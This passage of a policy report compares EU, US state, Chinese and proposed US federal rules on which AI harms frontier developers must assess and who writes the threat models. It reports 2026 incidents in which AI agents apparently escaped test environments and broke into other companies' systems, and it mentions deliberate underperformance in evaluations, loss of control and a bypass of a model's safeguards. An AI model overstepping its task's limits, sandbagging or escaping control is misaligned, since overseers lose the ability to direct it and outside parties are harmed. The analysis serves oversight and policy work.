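Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The models' instructions were to break in and find the hidden text, with no limit on where to look. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and the testers plainly meant them to stay inside the exercise, so the actions broke an implicit limit. The agencies recommend that developers give agents clear instructions about the scope of a task. This would make such cases easier to classify and might have prevented some of the incidents.

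They also tell developers to design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in it. A developer that accepts this advice has to include its own test environment in the threat model, even when everyone with access to it is trustworthy.

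## Harm categories in European, US state and Chinese rules

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are voluntary, but the European Union and three American states have written categories of harm into rules for the largest AI developers. In the EU, a developer has to build scenarios for each named harm, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In the states, a developer mainly has to publish how it assesses the risk and then follow what it has published. China's best-known list of AI risks is only guidance.

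### The duty in Article 55

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest testing duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* explains that Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models under standardised protocols. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, but Article 55 doesn't specify an attacker, a weapon or a test.

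*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing detail in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission appointed the independent experts who led the drafting, and it published the Code in July 2025. Following the Code is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

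### Four named risks and an open search

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes possible;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

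For both weapons and cyberattacks, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) defines the risk by whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the damage they could do. A developer therefore has to consider both novices and already capable attackers. The Code also covers weapons accidents, whereas the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline largely leaves out accidental harm.

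Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. They compile a list under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), based on what they know about the model, similar models, and past incidents and near-misses. The examples they must draw on include threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, discrimination, non-human welfare, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This requirement is much closer to what CDT and Data & Society wanted from the American guideline.

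Many of these harms may be excluded at the next step, though, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Much weaker image generators can already produce abusive imagery, so a developer could reasonably conclude that this grave harm is not a systemic risk under the Act. The open search is probably better at identifying new dangers from frontier models than at bringing familiar harms under the Code.

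### From a scenario to a test

For each risk on its final list, the developer writes scenarios in which the risk might become real, then models the risk by working out the pathways that could lead to harm. Samwald and colleagues note that people often call this threat modelling, but they avoided the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. So the Code requires signatories to write threat models under another name. It asks only for what is "appropriate", without specifying how many scenarios they need or how detailed these should be.

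The choice of scenario affects the testing because evaluators have to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. That may take little effort if the attackers are a gang typing requests into a chatbot, but evaluators may need to fine-tune the model and build software around it if the attackers are a state that has stolen the model's weights.

The Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods whoever the attacker is, which limits what a developer could gain by writing scenarios only about weak attackers. Evaluators also have to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

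Several other rules address weaknesses in red-teaming described earlier. Evaluation teams need expertise in the risk as well as technical skill, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Developers must test their safeguards under attack, and the testing must be more thorough the more the release decision depends on those safeguards. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the developer fails to find qualified people or the model is about as safe as an earlier one.

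To use the second exception, the developer must show that the new model scores at most trivially higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. It must also foresee no materially different scenario and have no other reason to think that the risk has grown. The earlier model can be one that was already on the market when the Code appeared, even though it was not assessed under the Code, if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This resembles the use of proxy models in the American guideline. It saves effort on models that add little, but any danger that evaluators missed in the earlier model could carry over to the new one.

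The Code describes an attacker in detail only when it covers model theft. Developers must protect their models against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This description is nearly a complete "actor" field for a threat profile. The Code doesn't describe people who would misuse a model as specifically, so two developers could test against very different attackers and both comply.

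### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

After the tests, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates may be numbers, bands or words such as "moderate". Murray and colleagues' objection to verbal ratings applies here too.

The Code is stricter about thresholds, requiring developers to define measurable capability tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's main list doesn't include manipulation. Both companies have signed the Code, so they need tiers for these risks in the frameworks they give to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these developers.

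The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case testing was weak, safeguards fail or the model later improves. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it and assess it again before proceeding.

The developer makes the decision but has to justify it in a report to the AI Office. The report includes the results of the risk modelling, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for safety would no longer hold. These conditions may be the most useful part for a regulator, who can check later whether any of them has occurred.

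### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55, but it means Meta has to find its own way to show compliance.

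The duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a developer's practices with the developer.

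The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the main subjects as protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. These questions are about whether a company runs a proper safety programme, and seem to have less to do with whether it is focusing on the right threats.

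The break-ins by AI agents then became the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. Signatories of the Code accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, which would seem to cover a company's internal tests. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so this may not settle the legal question.

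*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

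The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares it had 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in that team. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they expected only about 5 to 15 developers to be subject to the systemic-risk duties. A team of 38 can probably read the reports of 15 companies, but checking them is harder because it takes knowledge of virology, hacking and propaganda as well as machine learning. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

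### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Three American states regulate the same companies with much shorter lists of harms. The first of these laws was SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute either to killing or seriously injuring over 50 people or to property losses above $1 billion.

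The harm also has to come from a single incident involving certain conduct by the model, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The conduct can be any of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

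Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists exclusions, including risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions put a simple version of marginal risk into California law.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment adopted California's definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the same thresholds: "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or damage of "more than $1 billion".

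These thresholds define the size of the harm precisely, but not its likelihood. A developer that estimates a one in 10,000 chance that its model will help kill 51 people must decide for itself whether that risk is "foreseeable and material".

### A duty to publish, with tests of the company's choosing

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and implement a framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards, according to CalMatters. The developer must also summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* adds that under both states' laws, the framework explains how the developer approaches setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

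New York requires the same framework. In their transparency reports, large developers must summarise their risk assessments, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They must also provide summaries of risks from internal use every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the state's new oversight office, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

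Neither law seems to prescribe a particular test, attacker or level of effort for a red team. But the word "implement" means that a company that publishes a promise to red-team each model before release has to keep it. The legal duty to test is therefore about as demanding as the company's own framework. This gives the company a reason to promise less, or to write that it "may consider" a step, the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised in the voluntary frameworks.

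In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which is modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Unlike those laws, it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

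A compliance audit should catch a company that skips a test it promised or leaves a safeguard off for months, but it may miss a bad threat model. If a company's framework covers only lone amateurs, an auditor could find that the company ran every promised test and still not ask why it had left out organised groups.

The penalties are also much lower than Europe's for a large developer. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU's maximum for a company with annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A developer may care more about a damaging audit than about a $3 million fine, but only if customers or the public hear about the audit.

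### China's framework

China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes national cybersecurity standards. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, sorts risks into three classes: those inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models or their training data; those from how people apply it, such as cyberattacks; and wider consequences, such as effects on employment. The framework also covers AI that helps with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and AI that escapes human control.

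This list is much broader than California's and overlaps with the European one on the most severe harms. But the framework is guidance with no penalties of its own, and it doesn't require any company to write a threat model for weapons or loss of control. It could matter more later because TC260 also drafts standards that regulators can use when they write or enforce binding rules.

### What each list would catch

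The cases below show how the European and American definitions differ. No court or regulator has ruled on these cases, so the answers are interpretations of the texts.

| Case | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a model to help it extort money from thousands of small organisations | Probably cyber offence, if the attacks are sophisticated enough | Probably outside, because people direct the attacks and each one does limited damage |
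| A model gives a novice expert-level help with a weapon that could kill thousands | Covered | Covered |
| A well-meaning researcher follows a model's advice and accidentally releases a dangerous pathogen | Covered, if the model made the accident possible | Unclear, because the help has to concern a weapon |
| A government uses a model to mislead voters in another country | Harmful manipulation | Outside |
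| An agent escapes a test and enters another company's systems, doing little damage | Evidence about loss of control | The right kind of conduct but too little harm, though it may point to a larger risk |

The first case is many attacks like the hospital gang's. If criminals carried out 20,000 attacks in a year at an average cost of $100,000, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to $1 billion. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in autumn 2026 consisted mostly of attacks like these. A developer that modelled only what California and New York define as catastrophic could therefore overlook the kind of cyber harm that reached victims first.

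One can reasonably argue for such a high threshold, since ordinary criminal law already covers extortion and a short list lets developers concentrate on irreversible disasters. But the requirement that a cyberattack lack meaningful human oversight is harder to defend, because an attack that kills 60 hospital patients is just as catastrophic when a person is supervising the model.

### A fixed list or the company's own

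A fixed list makes sure that each company looks at the same harms. When companies chose for themselves, they chose different ones, and OpenAI keeps dangers that it can't measure off its main list. Under the European list, companies can't leave out manipulation because it is hard to measure. A regulator can also start by checking whether a company has assessed all four risks, which doesn't require trusting the company's judgement.

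The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should leave more to companies and start by requiring transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Companies also see their models first and may notice a threat before any legislature does. For example, a list of known catastrophes would not have led OpenAI's testers to check whether a speech model imitated the user's voice.

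The argument about speed is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. Google's models solved nearly all of a set of hard hacking challenges within about a year, so a statute requiring those challenges would already be of little use. The argument is a weaker objection to naming harms, because "cyber offence" will still describe a real danger long after today's tests are obsolete. The Code fixes four categories of harm but asks for state-of-the-art testing methods. Its drafters also wanted a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

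Requiring both a fixed list and an open search, as the Code does, seems better than requiring either alone, because companies can't drop an inconvenient category and still have to look for others. The open search is harder to enforce, since an official can easily see that a company has ignored a listed category such as manipulation but may not notice a danger that nobody has thought of.

Listing a harm in the rules doesn't guarantee a good threat model. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations in 2026, loss of control was already on the European list and the duty to assess systemic risks already applied. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies' scenarios resembled these break-ins, because the detailed reports go to the AI Office.

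The AI Office can compare developers' threat models and notice when one has missed a threat that another has modelled. When signatories identify risks, they have to take into account relevant information from the AI Office. Confidentiality rules would limit how much officials could pass on, but officials could warn about a type of scenario without revealing which developer had modelled it.

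## Harm categories at NIST and in proposed US federal law

No federal law specifies which dangers AI developers must assess, and California, New York and Illinois have written their own rules. In Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the federal government told developers which dangers to report on. It has since moved towards voluntary testing against a secret standard, and members of Congress have responded with several competing proposals.

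### The reporting list of 2023

Executive Order 14110 applied to "dual-use foundation models". Besides the dangers described earlier, the definition NIST quotes required that a model be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and be usable in a wide range of contexts. A company can quickly count parameters, but it needs something like a threat model to decide whether people could easily modify its model to do serious harm.

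Developers of these models had to tell the government how they performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. NIST had not yet written that guidance, so the order included a temporary list. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons;
- finding software flaws and developing exploits for them;
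- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

Only the first item named an actor, and none described a chain of tasks or specified how much harm would matter. The list also covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject.

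Once NIST issued its guidance, developers could still have ignored it in their own work, but they would have had to report how their models performed on tests based on it. NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guideline, was an obvious candidate for that guidance. It contains the most detailed federal instructions for writing a threat profile, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version since the second draft came out in January 2025. President Trump revoked the order that same month, ending the reporting duty that could have given the guideline some force.

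Compared with the 2023 list, the examples of "demonstrable risks" in the centre's remit after 2025 add chemical weapons and leave out influence and self-copying. These are only examples, so the centre can still study other dangers. Its parent agency addressed loss of control again in its October 2026 practices on control incidents, but these mostly cover containing AI agents and responding when containment fails, and they do not require companies to report anything.

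### A secret benchmark for hacking

The government took up testing again, this time through its security agencies, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models, and it ruled out mandatory licensing (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

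The agencies use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers to hand over covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The director of the NSA helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it.

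The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had not released the text as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and does not appear to have done so since.

The 2023 order required companies to report on subjects in a published list, but the government received only the companies' own results. The 2026 order lets government experts examine a model themselves before its release, which should produce better evidence, but developers can decline to take part. The tests also cover only one kind of harm, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons could fall below the threshold.

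On the day of the White House's AI executive order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, objected that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In the same statement, he argued that developers must share dangerous models with the government, citing novel biological weapons as well as hacking.

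The government did use compulsion ten days later, through export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees inside the United States. According to Mills, the department acted because a reported way around the safeguards could have given people unrestricted use of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models worldwide. On 26 June, the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls completely.

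Mills concludes that the government is prepared to regulate the release of models directly on national security grounds. The episode also shows that safeguards matter in such decisions. The department acted because someone had found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, a discovery that would not have changed the model's score on a benchmark of hacking ability.

### The centre's staff, budget and publications

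NIST's centre has had trouble keeping its leaders. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, one director was out within days of being hired in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

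Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre could gain influence and still lose the freedom to publish awkward results.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. NIST still issues guidance on how others should test, including its practices on control incidents, published in October, and its draft on uplift, opened for comment in November. But without the results of the government's own tests, outsiders can't tell which threats the centre has examined or whether its findings agree with the companies'.

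Funding also limits the centre. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. In February, the Office of Sen. Young (2026) announced a similar Senate bill, under which the centre would develop voluntary standards.

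The administration has relied more on promises from companies. In September, after AI agents had broken into several organisations, President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, which could at least give the public an official account of the threats that concern the government.

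### Six proposals in Congress

The proposals in Congress differ in which harms they cover, who decides what counts as dangerous, and who does the testing. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, has been with the Commerce Committee since September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to test the most advanced systems, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

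The other three are less advanced. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but had published no text by mid-September, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published in October. The last, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes regulating AI the way the government already regulates nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

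| Proposal | Harms | Who decides what is dangerous | Who tests or checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control, above a set size | Developers, within federal minimum requirements | Developers and outside assessors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
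| American AI Security Act | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Presumably the NSA | The NSA | Mandatory review before release |
| S. 2938 | Dangerous behaviour by the most advanced systems | Presumably the Department of Energy | The Department of Energy | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Under negotiation | In dispute | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court |
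| Cantwell's principles | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control and escapes from test environments | NIST | The government and third parties | Undecided |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies | Independent examiners | Stricter safeguards for more hazardous models, and penalties for hiding known risks |

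Nearly all of the NIST and proposed federal harm lists cover weapons and hacking. Mills's account of the American AI Security Act does not mention loss of control, although Gottheimer introduced the bill after the summer's incidents. An NSA review might still find that a model was good at breaking into networks. But hacking skill was no surprise in those incidents, because the developers were testing for it. Reviewers would have needed to examine the containment.

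None of the proposals gives manipulation the place it has in the European Code, and the influence item in the 2023 list has no clear successor. A federal law might also displace the state lists, in which case a harm that Congress left out might not be on any American list. Rep. Obernolte says in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that his bill creates a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would also override state AI laws.

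### What counts as catastrophic in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act uses California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident, but it adds cyber weapons to the weapons that a model must not help people develop or release.

California's definition may exclude an attack that a person supervised throughout, but the federal bill could cover it if the model had helped the attacker with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available. Like California's law, the bill would still not cover large numbers of small extortions.

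It also partly deals with the problem of release order in marginal risk. Developers can disregard the risk from information that people can already find somewhere other than in an AI model of the same general kind. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. The definition of weapons help is less clear on this, because it refers only to assistance that is "not publicly available", and a company might argue that help from a rival's chatbot is public.

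The bill's reporting rules cover loss of control more broadly. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, however little harm it causes, so the break-ins of 2026 could have been reportable even though they were far from catastrophic. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could dispute whether an agent that got out of a badly configured test was ever out of control. The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October could fill this gap. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add requirements for containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

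The bill covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that number, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, but could not lower it. This seems backwards for some threats, because if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, the Under Secretary could not bring that model under the law.

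### From federal minimum to outside verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, several parties would influence a threat model. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for company safety frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage. Each large developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would then publish a framework. The developer would have to explain which risk thresholds it uses, how it tests models against them, and how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework.

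So far this resembles the Illinois law and has the same weakness, that a compliance audit may miss a bad threat model. The FRONTIER Act goes further for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework itself was adequate. A good verifier could object that a company had left out an important attacker and recommend a correction.

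A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both, and the verifier has to judge whether it has done so. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails.

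Nobody can currently estimate such chances to within a factor of three, given how widely Murray and colleagues' estimates varied even for ransomware. The standard also gives companies a reason to overstate benefits. In practice, a verifier may have to answer an easier question instead, such as whether the company's threat models and safeguards are at least as good as its competitors'.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it. The threat of losing a licence would be the main incentive for verifiers to be careful, because the bill would also protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since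 a single claim could bankrupt a small organisation.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

### Who should write the threat models

Government agencies know the most about attackers. An intelligence service may know that a group is trying to buy laboratory equipment, or that a foreign state's hackers lack a particular skill. Either fact would change a threat profile, and a company would be unlikely to discover it. Agencies also have no product to sell. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent evaluations and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They argued that companies had not been fully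 transparent about loss-of-control incidents.

The argument from independence is weaker when the testing centre has no permanent director, reports informally to the White House and has stopped publishing its results. Agencies can come under political pressure just as companies come under commercial pressure, and a government that wants its own industry to win a race shares some of the companies' interests. Speed is also a problem. The agencies in *A Safety and Security Framework* would have six months to publish the first hazard levels. A committee of agencies is unlikely to revise a hazard level within days, which is how long OpenAI took to judge Astra's hacking ability in August.

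Companies know more about the models because they have the earliest versions, the records of customer use, and the staff who built them. They will often be the first to see a new ability, and they can write a threat profile for it the same week. But a company that assumes a weak attacker in its threat model can pass every test without falsifying anything. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave companies for finding unfamiliar risks also suggest that knowing a model well doesn't automatically lead to a broad threat model.

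OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. The company has also been lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). It could sincerely want regulation and also prefer one national rule to many state ones.

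Independent examiners could combine technical skill with some distance from both sides. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensing several competing verifiers is better than writing one testing method into law, because each can improve its methods as the science advances. But under the bill, a developer would hire its own verifier and might prefer one known for mild reports, so verifiers could end up competing for customers instead of improving their methods. Conflict-of-interest rules can forbid the crudest forms of this, but verifiers would still want to be hired again.

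To avoid this problem with the classified benchmark, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already do security work for the government, have secure facilities, and operate under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Using them would add time to a process that gives the government only 30 days with a model, although the federation considers the delay manageable.

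Examiners may also lack methods to apply. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI blueprint for a federal law because its central requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The same is largely true of the bills in Congress. A law can require an audit by a certain date, but without an agreed way to judge threat models, auditors will rely on personal judgement.

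A sensible division of the work would follow the fields of the threat profile, because each group knows something different. Agencies would describe the actor and developers would describe the model's role, much as the misuse guideline suggests. Examiners could then check that the chain of tasks was realistic and that the company had not left out an important actor.

Who does the testing could also depend on the harm. One of Cantwell's aides, quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), said that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might be well placed to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. That seems right, since much of the important information about weapons is secret, while little about a badly contained agent needs to be.

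Someone still needs to make the final decision when the contributors disagree, and the Senate negotiators appear to be stuck on who that should be. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who verify and test their models, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". For a threat with little public evidence, such as a state's plans for a new weapon, the government's judgement should probably prevail, because nobody else can see the basis for it. That argument doesn't apply to most cybercrime or to loss of control, where companies and outside researchers have much of the evidence.

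### Whether a secret threat model can bind

A requirement can bind a company even if the public never learns the reason for it, as long as the company knows what it has to do. Defence contractors routinely meet classified specifications, because cleared employees can read them. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter in June although outsiders had only a general description of the danger.

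A secret requirement is much less useful to other developers. They learned from the June episode that the government might act if someone got past a model's safeguards, but not how serious the bypass had to be or what repair would have satisfied the department. Similarly, a developer that has not joined the voluntary programme can't tell whether its next model would be covered under the classified benchmark, so it can't design its own tests to match. Smaller companies without security-cleared staff are at a particular disadvantage.

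Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer. If the classified benchmark became obsolete as quickly as Google's hacking challenges did, it would be fixed only if the few people allowed to see it noticed and the NSA director decided that a standard he or she had helped set was no longer adequate. The federation objects that no outside expert can catch such an error.

There are still good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Detailed profiles can help attackers, and developers could train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. But these reasons apply mostly to the chain of tasks and the tests themselves. The government could publish which harms it tests for, roughly which attackers it considers and what follows from a bad result without revealing either. The European Code does this for model theft. *A Safety and Security Framework* would have agencies publish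 hazard levels similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories, which can follow the rules for a dangerous pathogen without anyone publishing how a terrorist might use it.

Under the Senate negotiators' draft, a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. A judge can examine classified evidence in private, but the company's lawyers would need enough detail to dispute it. The company's engineers may also be the only people able to show that the government had misunderstood a test.

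The FRONTIER Act would require more explanation than the current framework does. An emergency order would have to describe with "reasonable particularity" the circumstances that created the danger, state when the Secretary would lift the order, and describe any correction that could solve the problem. The Secretary would also have to set out the factual basis in writing before making an order final. One provision might give the Secretary a small reason to keep methods unpublished. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the department would first have to apply them in a technical assessment, but it could skip that step if the Secretary had published none.
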